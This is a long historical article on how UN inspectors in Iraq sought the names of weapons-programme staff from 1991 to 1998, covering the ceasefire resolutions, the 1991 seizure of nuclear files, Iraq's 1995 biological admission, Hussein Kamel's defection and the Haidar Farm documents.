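# Iraq's lists of weapons programme personnel and the UN inspectors, 1991–2003

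## The inspections in Iraq and why inspectors asked for names

From 1991 to 2003 the United Nations was responsible for disarming Iraq. After the Gulf War the Security Council forbade Iraq to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. It sent inspectors to find any that Iraq had, see them destroyed, and make sure Iraq did not build them again. Work on any of the forbidden weapons counted as a proscribed programme.

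The inspectors spent most of their effort on warheads, tonnes of chemical agent, production equipment and files, but they also tried to learn who had worked in the programmes. They took names from seized papers, interviews and defectors. In December 2002, they formally demanded a list from Iraq under Security Council resolution 1441.

### The ceasefire terms of 1991

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687*. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them. It also had to give up any material usable in nuclear weapons.

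Iraq had 15 days to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of everything forbidden. The Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan for inspection and disposal, and the inspectors had a further 45 days from the plan's approval to carry it out. Once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse. Iraq therefore had a strong economic reason to satisfy the inspectors or appear to satisfy them.

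Iraq met the first deadline. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles on 18 April 1991 and said it had no biological weapons programme. It sent revised declarations on 16 May.

The system had three steps: Iraq would disclose its weapons programmes, inspectors would verify the disclosures, and the forbidden items would then be eliminated. UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission that did most of the inspecting in the 1990s, set out these steps in its closing report on disarmament, which two ambassadors passed to the Security Council in *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Verification would have been a fairly modest job if inspectors had only had to compare an honest account with what was on the ground. But Hans Blix (2003), who headed the later inspections, told the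 Council in *An Update on Inspection* that "declare and verify" had too often turned into "hide and seek". The inspectors had to map the programmes themselves through site visits, interviews, and inquiries with suppliers and intelligence services.

In August 1998 Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof to UNSCOM, arguing that UNSCOM must certify Iraq's compliance unless it could show that Iraq still held forbidden items. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled the most basic information and that errors would be likely if the inspectors had to supply the proof. This reasoning applies especially to personnel, because Iraq was in a position to know whom it had employed, while the inspectors could only reconstruct that information.

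### Who inspected, and when

At first, UNSCOM inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear one with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission* recounts that the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus led the commission until mid-1997 and the Australian Richard Butler led it for the next two years. By the end of 1999, governments had lent UNSCOM more than a thousand experts from over 40 countries, as it had no large permanent staff of its own. It sent more than 250 missions to Iraq up to December 1998.

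Both bodies withdrew their staff that month, just before the United States and the United Kingdom began three days of air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*. Inspections did not resume for almost four years.

In the meantime, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inherited UNSCOM's archives and unfinished duties. The archives mattered in the later dispute over names because UNMOVIC started with the names UNSCOM had collected and could compare them with any Iraq supplied. Blix took office in March 2000, but Iraq refused to admit his inspectors until September 2002. According to UNMOVIC's chronology, inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, less than four months later. The IAEA again handled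 the nuclear side.

### What Iraq had to declare

The 15-day declaration was an inventory of weapons, materials and facilities, but the Council soon wanted a history of the programmes as well. In August 1991 it voted 15 to 0 for a resolution demanding "full, final and complete disclosure" of every aspect of them, as *U.N. Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991) reported. Iraq's answers became known as full, final and complete declarations. Each was a formal account of what Iraq had researched, bought, made, used and destroyed in one past programme. Iraq resubmitted them several times over the decade.

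Iraq also had to declare its current dual-purpose sites and activities and update the declaration every six months, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994). Much of the equipment that can make weapons also has ordinary uses in vaccine plants, breweries, or pesticide and fertiliser factories, and the inspectors called such equipment dual-purpose. UNSCOM wrote standard forms for these declarations. The forms for biological sites covered activities, equipment, imports and exports, and "technical expertise". That last heading extended the reporting to the people at a site, though it fell some way short of a request for a staff list. Inspectors also asked for organisational charts of biological sites, and obtained them in the summer of 1994 after earlier requests had gone unanswered.

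### Correct and complete

A declaration must be both correct, meaning that every statement in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Checking each requires different evidence, and much of the trouble in Iraq came from checking completeness.

An inspector tests whether a declaration is correct by checking the definite claims in it. For example, Iraq declared that a group of special missile warheads had never held chemical agents. UNSCOM dug up the remnants and sent samples to laboratories, which found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX. Iraq also declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number dropped at 13,000.

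An inspector checking whether a declaration is complete has no entry to start from, because a missing item does not appear on the page. In January 1994, for example, Iraq returned the biological forms for 35 sites with some questions unanswered, and UNSCOM sent a revised version in March. Teams then visited the declared sites and found equipment that Iraq should have listed. In June and July another team inspected both declared and undeclared sites and concluded that eight of the undeclared ones needed monitoring. A further mission that summer found still more. Inspectors could not have found the eight sites by checking the 35 forms line by line, so they had to visit places that were not on Iraq's list.

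UNSCOM's main accounting method had the same weakness. For each class of weapon, UNSCOM drew up a material balance, which compared the quantity Iraq had made or imported with the quantities it had used, lost, destroyed or still held. If the two sides matched, every declared item was accounted for. But the starting total was often Iraq's own figure, so the two sides could match even if Iraq had declared too little. According to the report circulated by Türk and van Walsum, UNSCOM had not verified the declared totals in every case.

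In October 1994 the United Nations report described UNSCOM as close to fully understanding Iraq's past programmes. Ten months later a senior Iraqi general left the country, a large cache of documents came to light, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years. It had to revise favourable findings it had already given the Council, most of which relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

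Inspectors can check whether a list of staff is correct by meeting the people on it and asking what they did. To find out who is missing, they need names from another source, which is one reason UNSCOM and later UNMOVIC kept their own record.

### The legal basis for asking about people

The inspectors gained the right to ask about people bit by bit. Resolution 687 obliges Iraq to declare weapons, materials and facilities, but it gives the inspectors no express right to see records or question anyone. It mentions weapons personnel only once, when it bans other states from supplying Iraq with staff for training or technical support. The only lists of people it requires are of Kuwaitis and other foreigners whom Iraq was to help return home.

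Inspectors gained the right to interview a few weeks later, through an exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq's foreign minister that took effect on 14 May 1991. The clause quoted by UNSCOM allowed them to request, examine and copy "any record, data or information" relevant to their work, and to "conduct interviews". It does not specify whom they could interview, where, or whether an Iraqi official could sit in. The last point proved awkward, and in 2002 the Council gave inspectors an explicit right to private interviews.

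*Security Council resolution 707* (1991) demanded full disclosure from Iraq in August 1991, when Iraq was concealing material. It strengthened the inspectors' right to documents by requiring immediate and unrestricted access to records as well as to sites and equipment. According to the 1994 United Nations report, the 1991 resolutions also obliged Iraq to answer the commission's questions fully and promptly. On that reading, an inspector could ask who had run a given plant and Iraq had to answer, eleven years before any formal demand for a list.

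*Security Council resolution 715* of 11 October 1991 put into force two long-term monitoring plans, one for UNSCOM and one for the IAEA, to keep Iraq from rebuilding what it had lost. The plans obliged Iraq to supply regular information that was, in UNSCOM's summary, "full, complete, correct and timely", so both tests of a declaration were now part of Iraq's legal duty. The summary lists activities, sites, facilities, materials and other items to be reported, but does not mention staff.

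At the UN Security Council meeting on the resolution, Iraq's representative called the plan "a new type of occupation", and Iraq did not accept the resolution until 26 November 1993. The plans also required Iraq to pass a law forbidding anyone under its jurisdiction to work on the banned weapons. When Iraq sent a draft, UNSCOM asked for wording that would oblige people to cooperate with inspectors and protect them from punishment for doing so. The request was sensible because the inspectors depended on what Iraqi scientists would tell them. In January 2003 Blix was still calling the legislation required by the resolutions long overdue.

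In June 1997 the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's refusal to grant interviews, according to UNSCOM's list of resolutions. The fourth paragraph of the Council's Resolution 1284, which established UNMOVIC, gives the new body access to sites, equipment and records, and to all officials and other persons under the Iraqi government's authority "whom UNMOVIC wishes to interview".

This right is broad, but inspectors could use it only to interview people they already knew about. The paragraph did not itself oblige Iraq to supply names. Three years later, UNMOVIC based its request for names on resolution 1441.

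### What a list of names was for

Blix gave the Council two reasons for wanting a personnel list from Iraq, naming people who had worked in a proscribed programme. The first was to find witnesses. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 with no inspectors present, and it said the relevant papers were gone too. Blix replied that if Iraq could not produce documents, it should at least produce the engineers, scientists and managers, since "large weapons programmes are moved and managed by people".

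There was already some evidence that this could work. In November 1993 inspectors proposed seminar-style meetings with former officials of the chemical programme. In April 1994 a team pursuing the same questions in Iraq obtained a handwritten list of the letters of credit behind the programme's imports. UNSCOM regarded this as a major breakthrough, although many entries were vague and foreign governments were slow to confirm them. Witnesses could also direct inspectors to documents, and more than once Iraq produced documents after saying that they did not exist. A list of personnel would let the inspectors choose their witnesses, instead of questioning only people Iraq put forward or whose names they had found themselves.

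A second use of the names is to check the declared size and structure of a programme. Blix did not state this purpose, but he came close when he compared the roughly 400 names Iraq had first supplied with the more than 3,500 in the inspectors' own record. A weapons programme needs chemists, engineers, buyers and managers in rough proportion to what it makes. If a declaration describes a small research effort but the list names staff from several production departments, either the declaration or the list is wrong. Names arranged by workplace can also expose a unit that the declaration omits. These inferences depend on whom the list is meant to include. Two honest people could count the same programme very differently if only one of them included technicians, guards and drivers.

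Blix's other stated reason was that it could be useful to learn that people from the old programmes now worked "in peaceful sectors". UNSCOM had built an elaborate system for tracking equipment. By October 1994 it had tagged more than 1,300 permitted missiles so that nobody could secretly extend their range, and it had asked for 30 days' notice before Iraq moved or altered inventoried equipment at biological sites. People who know how to make a nerve agent or enrich uranium are harder to track than missiles, and after December 1998 no inspectors were in the country to try. One question Blix put to the Council in January 2003 was what, if anything, Iraq had illegally made or bought since then. Learning that a former weapons team had scattered to universities and fertiliser plants would have given inspectors mild evidence that its programme had ended, while learning that the team still worked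 together under a new name would have given them a reason to visit.

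## 1991 to 1994: names found in seized nuclear files and missing from early declarations

In its first declarations Iraq admitted having chemical weapons and long-range missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes, so it declared no staff for them. Inspectors could ask Iraq who had run its chemical plants, but they had to prove that the nuclear and biological programmes existed before they could ask which physicists and microbiologists had worked in them.

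UN inspectors seized Iraq's nuclear files in Baghdad in September 1991, but Iraq did not admit to a biological weapons programme until July 1995.

### How the nuclear denial broke down

According to an IAEA record, the United Kingdom called Iraq's first two nuclear declarations seriously deficient and accused Iraq of a concerted campaign to mislead the agency. Above all, Iraq had hidden how it enriched uranium. It used calutrons, machines with very large magnets that separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. The United States had used them in the 1940s and then dropped them as inefficient.

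David Kay, an American political scientist on the IAEA's staff, described how inspectors found Iraq's calutrons in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Satellite analysts noticed that Iraq had buried large objects near its main nuclear research centre just before the first IAEA team arrived, and was digging them up as the team left. Kay arrived with a second team in June 1991. Iraq kept the team out of one military base after another while it moved the objects. Eventually Kay told his escorts only that he was going "toward" a base they knew about, then crossed the highway to the gate of a different one. Its commander refused to let him in but allowed three inspectors to climb a water tower, from which they saw vehicles leaving at the back. Other inspectors drove round and photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles carrying the calutrons.

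Kay believed the commander did not know what was on his base because the security services had put it there without telling him. Such secrecy would leave gaps in even an honest staff list, since a manager can only name people who did work he knows about.

The scientists also revealed information when they spoke to inspectors. Late one night, when Iraq was still denying that it had a weapons programme, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar summoned the inspectors to his ministry office. Jaffar was a physicist who had worked at the European laboratory CERN, and Kay regarded him as the real head of the Iraqi programme. He told them that Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon if it had wanted to, and described in detail how it would have done so. Kay thought that only someone who had done the work could have known some of those details. Other scientists, most of whom spoke excellent English, got caught up in technical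 conversations and answered too fully. By the end of the second mission, Iraqi officials had started to insist that the scientists speak Arabic through Iraqi translators.

These conversations were useful, but Iraq had chosen many of the people the inspectors spoke to. The official it first nominated to deal with Kay's team was the programme's second-ranking scientist. The inspectors needed Iraq's records to find the people it had not put forward.

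### The September 1991 inspection

Kay led 44 inspectors into Baghdad in late September. Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, went with them and described the preparations in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Robert Gallucci* (1998). Inspectors had usually told Iraq the evening before where they wanted to go. This time they asked their Iraqi minders to be at the hotel at 5:30 a.m. and would not say where they were going. They had already sent people to watch the building they planned to inspect, and carried video cameras to film anyone taking things in or out.

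Coalition bombing had destroyed a wall of the first building, and the lifts did not work. Inside, the inspectors found boxes that Iraq had marked top secret. The papers in them included designs for a nuclear weapon and came from Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3, the cover name for Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Gallucci recalled that the inspectors found the most sensitive material in this building, before the better-known confrontation in the car park. He also thought that the scientist behind the programme came to the building and appeared on the inspectors' tapes. He called him "Jabar", probably a slip for Jaffar.

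Iraq blocked the inspectors' exit. The President of the Security Council said in a press release of 23 September (United Nations, 1991) that an Iraqi liaison officer had forbidden the team to remove documents and had promised a decision at 7:30 that evening. Iraqi officials then confiscated some of the papers, according to UNSCOM's chronology. The next day, the inspectors collected a second set of documents at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission and refused to give it up.

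Armed guards kept the inspectors in the commission's car park for four days. They slept in six cars and a bus, and Kay gave live interviews to CNN by satellite telephone. Gallucci said they had brought their own food and water and could have stayed for more than a week. They could not have held out like this a few months earlier, when they depended on Iraqi buses.

The inspectors' legal authority to seize the files was a little less clear than they made it sound. When Gallucci was asked on what basis they had taken files from a government office, he cited Resolution 687, which has no express provision on records. The May 1991 exchange of letters and Resolution 707 gave them better grounds, but both cover photocopying a file more clearly than removing the original.

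The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that Iraq agreed to let the papers leave but demanded an inventory of what the team had taken. Kay and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on how to prepare it, and the soldiers withdrew shortly before 1 a.m. The inspectors were to photocopy the documents for Iraq, duplicate the videotapes and list the contents of each roll of film. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, expected this to take about five hours.

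The team left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington*. A later article in the same newspaper, *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*, gave a figure of 45,000 pages from two sites. The larger figure may include papers from the first building, but the newspaper did not explain the difference.

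The copies weakened the inspectors' position, because Iraq would now know which names they held. Iraqi officials already tended to admit only what the other side could prove. Gallucci once asked a senior official whether Iraq had shown the inspectors all its centrifuge equipment, and the official said it had. Gallucci then produced German export records for items missing from Iraq's declarations, and the official offered to take him to the equipment the next day. When Gallucci complained, the official told him, "This is not a cooperative endeavor we are engaged in." Iraq could do the same with people, confirming the scientists named in the seized files and leaving out the rest.

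### Staff records among the files

Several accounts from that week report that the inspectors had found the names of programme staff. Kay said the material included data identifying the senior people who ran the nuclear weapons programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi Files Seized By UN Inspectors Seen As Possible 'Hit Lists'* reported that the seized papers included lists of Iraqis involved in the programme. Iraq described the papers as personnel files. None of these accounts mentions payroll records, and Kay's 2000 interview does not discuss the staff papers.

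A personnel file normally gives someone's post, department, superior and training. If inspectors sort enough of these files by department, they get a rough organisation chart, which they can compare with the sites and activities the state has declared. Gallucci described UNSCOM's general method similarly, saying that it wanted a full picture of each programme so that inspectors would know something was missing if a piece did not fit.

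Iraq's complaint to the Security Council, summarised below, described the people in the copied files as "industrial and metallurgical personnel". The phrase could cover ordinary factory staff, but also the metallurgists a bomb programme needs to cast and shape uranium metal. Finding metallurgists in nuclear files would give inspectors a reason to ask about weapon design as well as enrichment, though they would still have to find out what each person had done beyond the job title.

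The inspectors also looked for staff they expected to find but had not. Because Iraq had close ties with the Soviet Union, Kay's colleagues expected to meet physicists trained in Moscow. Iraqi scientists told them that there were none, and that most of the senior people had studied in the West, a few in East Germany, and many of the younger ones in Baghdad. The inspectors did not believe this at first, but the equipment was consistent with it. Iraq had built its calutrons from American plans and based its centrifuges on a German, Dutch and British design. Kay found little evidence of a hidden Soviet-trained group. Looking for missing kinds of staff is one of the few ways to check whether a list of people is complete without a second list, and it works only if the inspectors have good reason to expect a certain kind of person.

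The seized files were also incomplete. Iraq later handed over a 198-page progress report by the team at Al Atheer, the site responsible for designing and making the weapon. The report covered June 1990 to June 1991, a period the IAEA said was missing from the seized documents. Iraqi officials also explained how another establishment, Al Qa Qaa, had contributed to the explosive package that sets off the bomb. A complete staff list for Al Atheer could therefore have left out people at Al Qa Qaa who worked on the same weapon.

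On 12 October 1991 the next IAEA team put questions to Iraqi officials, who finished answering them during a later inspection. The report on that inspection, circulated by the United Nations, called the answers "vague and general", especially on questions drawn from the seized progress reports. The inspectors could now recognise vague answers because they had Iraqi documents to compare them with.

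Kay told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved in the nuclear programme, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. If those groups are separate, a list of scientists alone would be about a quarter as long as a full list. The inspectors had found the machines, but Kay warned that the know-how was still "firmly in the hands of the Iraqi personnel" who had run the programme. Ekéus had a hunch that enrichment had stopped, but he noted that Iraq still employed many people in nuclear research. The Christian Science Monitor quoted a Washington report that having the names would make it "easier to monitor any attempt to resume the program".

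### Iraq's objections

On 24 September, while the team was in the car park, Iraq (1991) complained to the President of the Security Council that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying personal files. Another Iraqi letter, circulated by the United Nations, accused the inspectors of preparing a campaign of terror against staff and their families, and of endangering their lives. Iraq said it feared American and Israeli intelligence services in particular.

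The complaint about photocopying was weak under the rules, because Iraq had accepted the inspectors' right to copy any relevant record. The fear of assassination is harder to dismiss. In March 1990 an apparently professional killer had shot Gerald Bull, a Canadian scientist who was designing a giant gun for Iraq, outside his Brussels apartment. The UN saw similar risks to its own inspectors, and withheld most of their names to protect them from terrorists.

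Iraq had another reason to object, because the files exposed a programme it had denied. Iraqi staff may also have had more to fear from their own government than from anyone abroad. Kay reported, as hearsay, that the commander who let inspectors up the water tower was shot the next day. Whatever Iraq's motive, the danger it raised could still be real, and the inspectors had to decide who could see the names.

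In the week of the standoff, Ekéus said that only governments that asked were given the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, although UNSCOM might publish some later. The Los Angeles Times reports of his remarks mention no corresponding rule for Iraqi scientists. Kay said that the UN and the IAEA were not secure, and he thought it pointless for the UN to classify documents that it could not keep secret.

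### The calls to Washington

Iraq's complaint became more plausible on 30 September, when an UNSCOM spokesman admitted that inspectors had briefed the US State Department on the documents by satellite telephone during the first two days of the siege. UN officials in New York had ordered the inspectors to stop when they learned of the briefings. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ekéus said that the briefings might be understandable in the circumstances but were "not the procedure", and the Secretary-General's spokesman called them "regrettable and improper". The UN later apologised officially.

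Iraqi officials had been saying that the inspection team was a front for the United States, led by a CIA agent. After the telephone calls, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, accused Kay by name (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Kay denied any association with the CIA.

The admission shows that inspectors gave one government the contents of Iraqi documents through a channel that the UN had not approved. It does not fully support Iraq's conclusion, because it does not show that Kay worked for the CIA or that the inspection had any purpose other than finding a forbidden weapons programme, which it did find. It is also unclear from the admission whether anyone read out the names of Iraqi staff. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American officials were interested in the companies behind the programme and told reporters that the papers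 might contain a master list of foreign suppliers.

Other evidence supported Iraq's side, though. Of the 44 inspectors, 27 were American. Gallucci said that UNSCOM asked governments for technical experts and never for spies, but it also did not ask where the experts had worked before. UNSCOM would probably not have known if one of them had an intelligence background. This is a fair account of how it recruited people, but the process would not have screened out intelligence officers.

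Inspectors also passed information to intelligence services through an approved channel, which matters more for the question of names. Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that, on Ekéus's instructions, he took his teams to a facility in Bahrain, originally run by the United States and Britain, for briefings before missions and sometimes for debriefings afterwards. The intelligence services told the inspectors where to look, and he reasoned that their next tip would be better if they learned what the inspectors had found. Kay agreed that information from the inspections went back to national governments. He also took a declared KGB officer on his team into the facility for a briefing.

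This evidence does not prove that the CIA led the mission, but it supports a narrower complaint, that an Iraqi scientist whose name reached the inspectors had good reason to think it could reach Washington, with or without an unauthorised telephone call. Kay replied that all inspectors gather intelligence, in the sense of finding out what others want to hide, and that Iraq had made this necessary by not declaring its programme. His reply is a good defence of surprise inspections but a weaker answer to the complaint about scientists' names, because an honest Iraqi declaration would have given the inspectors many of the same names. Iraq returned to the accusation of spying in 2002, when a new group of inspectors asked for its staff lists.

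### The biological researchers

Inspectors had no comparable set of files on the biological programme. By September 1991, according to an American analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Iraq had dropped its first denial and admitted to some research and development, but it still denied trying to make weapons. If that were true, Iraq would have had scientists and laboratory staff to declare, but nobody who had produced agents in bulk or filled bombs with them.

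According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Iraq decided towards the end of 1987 to move from research and pilot-scale production to making biological agents on a large scale, and in April 1988 it began building a plant for this at Al Hakam. It later chose to put biological agents in a bomb it had developed for chemical weapons and in the warheads of its Al Hussein missiles. This account therefore left out production staff as well as engineers who worked on munitions. Iraq admitted to having chemical and missile programmes, and an honest staff list for either could have included some of those engineers without revealing that they had also worked on biological weapons.

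After the Gulf War, Iraq decided to conceal its biological weapons programme and converted Al Hakam into a civilian plant. A staff list for such a site could name everyone correctly and still be misleading about their past work. The organisational charts of biological sites that inspectors obtained in 1994 had the same limitation, because a chart shows employees' current jobs and not necessarily those they held in 1990.

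The Washington Institute's *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997) says that by the summer of 1991 UN inspectors had concluded that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, whatever it claimed. But officials said that biological and chemical inspections had fallen behind the nuclear ones because of concern for the inspectors' safety. A team of 13 biological inspectors was due in Iraq the week after the standoff. Over the next few years UNSCOM put many of its questions about biology on its standard declaration forms.

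An inspector can learn from a form that a plant employs microbiologists, but one who has grown anthrax for bombs may have the same qualifications as one at a vaccine factory. To tell them apart, an inspector has to ask about particular years, projects and colleagues, and needs independent evidence to check the answers against. Kay's successors on the nuclear side could take their questions from Iraq's own progress reports, but UNSCOM's biologists had to build up their evidence from other sources. According to UNMOVIC, they did not have an overwhelming case until early 1995.

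## 1995 to 1998: how inspectors built their own record of programme staff

In March 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM a new declaration of its past biological work. It described a small defensive research programme that had employed ten people between 1985 and autumn 1990. According to the United Nations report of October 1995, the declaration differed so much from what UNSCOM already knew that UNSCOM saw no merit in trying to verify it.

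Over the next three and a half years UNSCOM gathered information about the programmes and their staff from defectors, documents, suppliers, interviews and Iraq's later declarations. The inspectors added the names to their own record, which held more than 3,500 by January 2003.

### The admission of 1 July 1995

Much of UNSCOM's early evidence concerned purchases. In April 1995 the United Nations reported that an Iraqi import office had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospital tests, but by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, though the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of 1 kg or less because an opened pack spoils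 quickly.

UNSCOM could account for only about 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had been destroyed in riots after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. Iraq had earlier offered documents to prove that the health ministry received the medium, but then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

A potential supplier confirmed to UNSCOM that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax known to suit weapons. Iraq denied this. UNSCOM also had information from a supplier about an order for special air filters for a laboratory building at Al Hakam, a site that Iraq called an animal-feed plant. Iraq denied that order too, and said it had lost the relevant page of the building plans.

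None of this identified a weapons scientist, but 39 tonnes of growth medium was far more than ten researchers would need, so UNSCOM had good reason to think Iraq had left people out. From December 1994 its teams audited the ten sites where the information was most contradictory. They interviewed Iraqis about the past military programme, and at the sites of most concern they tried to find out who worked there, who gave the orders and who reported to whom.

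On 5 February 1995, Iraq's leaders discussed the biological file and how Ekéus might interpret it, according to the summary of the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). At the end of May, Tariq Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq would address the biological file in late June if UNSCOM and the IAEA declared the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed.

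Ekéus's June report was encouraging, although he did not close the files. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of the report, UNSCOM had a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes, and Iraq no longer had their essential elements. Aziz found the report positive enough, and on 1 July Iraq admitted in a short oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced agents, but denied ever putting them into weapons.

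UNSCOM credits its own investigations and "irrefutable evidence" for the admission. That is a fair account of why Iraq admitted what it did, since it had denied everything until its explanations failed, but the hope of sanctions relief probably explains the timing better. Hussein Kamel often gets the credit, but he did not leave Baghdad until five weeks after the admission.

After 1 July, inspectors could ask who had produced anthrax at Al Hakam, but they still could not get Iraq to say who had filled bombs with it. Later that month, an UNSCOM team reviewed Iraq's draft declaration and noticed a pattern in its gaps, which seemed designed to hide any evidence of finished weapons or of a connection with the military. Those gaps would also have hidden the people involved.

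### Hussein Kamel's defection

Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries since 1987. He left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August 1995. Three days earlier Iraq had formally submitted its new biological declaration, still denying that it had made weapons. Aziz had then told Ekéus that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August.

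Iraq withdrew the threat within a week of Kamel's departure. It invited Ekéus back and told him that Kamel had secretly ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors. On 17 August it disowned the declaration it had submitted less than two weeks earlier and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi general suggested that Ekéus visit a farm on his way to the airfield. His team found boxes of documents on all the weapons programmes in a locked chicken house at the farm, which became known as Haidar Farm.

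Ekéus first interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August, after these events. The defection had its largest effects because Iraq had to assume that Kamel would talk and preferred to make the disclosures itself.

Iraq's new account also changed the number of staff. It said that ten people had worked on biological weapons at the Muthanna State Establishment at the end of 1985. The group moved to Al Salman in 1987 and then grew to about 18. Eight people, possibly including some of the 18, made botulinum toxin at a plant at Taji in 1988, and Iraq then built Al Hakam. In its March declaration, Iraq may therefore have taken a correct figure of ten for 1985 and applied it to the next five years as well. UNSCOM stressed that it had not yet verified the new account either.

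### What a defector could add

UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File*, the record of the Amman interview, shows how inspectors used a defector. The meeting lasted about three hours, with an interpreter. Ekéus and his colleague Nikita Smidovich brought a diagram of the biological programme, explained it to Kamel and let him comment.

Kamel described connections that a formal staff chart would leave out. He said that a chemical engineer called Saadi had been directly involved in the biological programme, and he explained how the scientists had moved between sites. He also said that a man who had worked on the nerve agent VX now had a civilian job, and that another former Muthanna employee, whose name he could not remember, ran a glass factory.

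Showing Kamel the diagram made it hard to tell what he knew from what the inspectors had told him. When he could not name the doctor who had once been in charge of a scientist called Taha, Smidovich suggested "Hindawi" and Kamel agreed. Kamel said there had been very few biological missile warheads. Ekéus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given five days earlier, and Kamel agreed again. Someone who later found the figure in both Iraq's account and Kamel's could easily count it as two independent reports. The inspectors would have learned more by asking for names and numbers first and showing the diagram afterwards.

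Kamel was also wrong about some things. He said the VX programme had ended after the war with Iran, and he did not remember Iraq making chemical weapons again before the Gulf War, except perhaps in very small amounts. From the farm documents and later Iraqi admissions, UNSCOM concluded that the VX programme had continued until December 1990. Kamel may have forgotten, lied or never known. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated the programmes after the 2003 invasion, noted that he had no technical training, so he was a better witness on who had been in charge than on the chemistry.

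Kamel also had personal grudges. He called Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, a "professional liar" and useless at his job. An inspector should not remove a man from the record on the word of a former boss who disliked him. But Kamel dismissed a faxed document connected with Hamza as a forgery, and the IAEA had already reached the same conclusion.

Kamel's evidence was most useful when the inspectors had a specific doubt. Iraq had described its uranium centrifuge project in detail but insisted that it had developed the machines at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA believed that the work had taken place at Rashdiyah, a former agriculture ministry site. Kamel confirmed this and said that nobody from the nuclear department at Tuwaitha had worked on the project. Iraq could have named every centrifuge engineer and still misled the inspectors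 about where they worked.

In February 1996 Kamel returned to Iraq, supposedly with a promise of a pardon, and members of his clan killed him. Inspectors could no longer question him again to check his statements. They faced a harder problem with defectors whose position in a programme they could not confirm, including those who later made claims about mobile laboratories.

### The Haidar Farm documents

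Patrick Cockburn, reporting from Amman, said there were 147 boxes. UNSCOM counted well over half a million pages, most of them on the nuclear programme, along with microfiches, videotapes and computer disks. The IAEA noted that the papers covered administrative as well as technical matters.

Records like these are valuable because they were written for colleagues, not inspectors. A research paper or project file can link a person to a site and a year, the kind of evidence UNSCOM's biologists had lacked.

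Documents could also show that Iraq had described a programme too narrowly. Iraq had declared that its VX programme ran from April 1987 to September 1988 and never went beyond laboratory scale. After reading the farm papers and confronting Iraqi officials with them, UNSCOM concluded that the programme began by May 1985 and reached industrial scale. Under the declared dates, Iraq could have left a chemist who worked on VX only in 1986 or 1990 off a staff list without contradicting itself. The papers also led Iraq to admit that sites other than Muthanna had worked on chemical weapons, which gave inspectors new places to look for staff.

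But the boxes were far from a full archive. Iraqi officials said that in summer 1991 a "high authority" had told site directors to pack their important documents for the security services, and the directors took this to mean papers on production technology. UNSCOM found nothing from the headquarters of the military industries and did not have the defence ministry's archives. It also suspected that Iraq still held production records and files on its purchasing networks. A staff record compiled from the boxes alone would probably have included many engineers but too few buyers, senior officials and army officers.

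Iraq had also chosen when to hand the boxes over and had supplied the story about where they came from. Experts who reviewed the biological file in 1998 could not establish the boxes' source. The inspectors therefore could not treat the absence of a name from the papers as evidence that the person had not taken part, although the papers may have been genuine and many of them damaged Iraq's own case.

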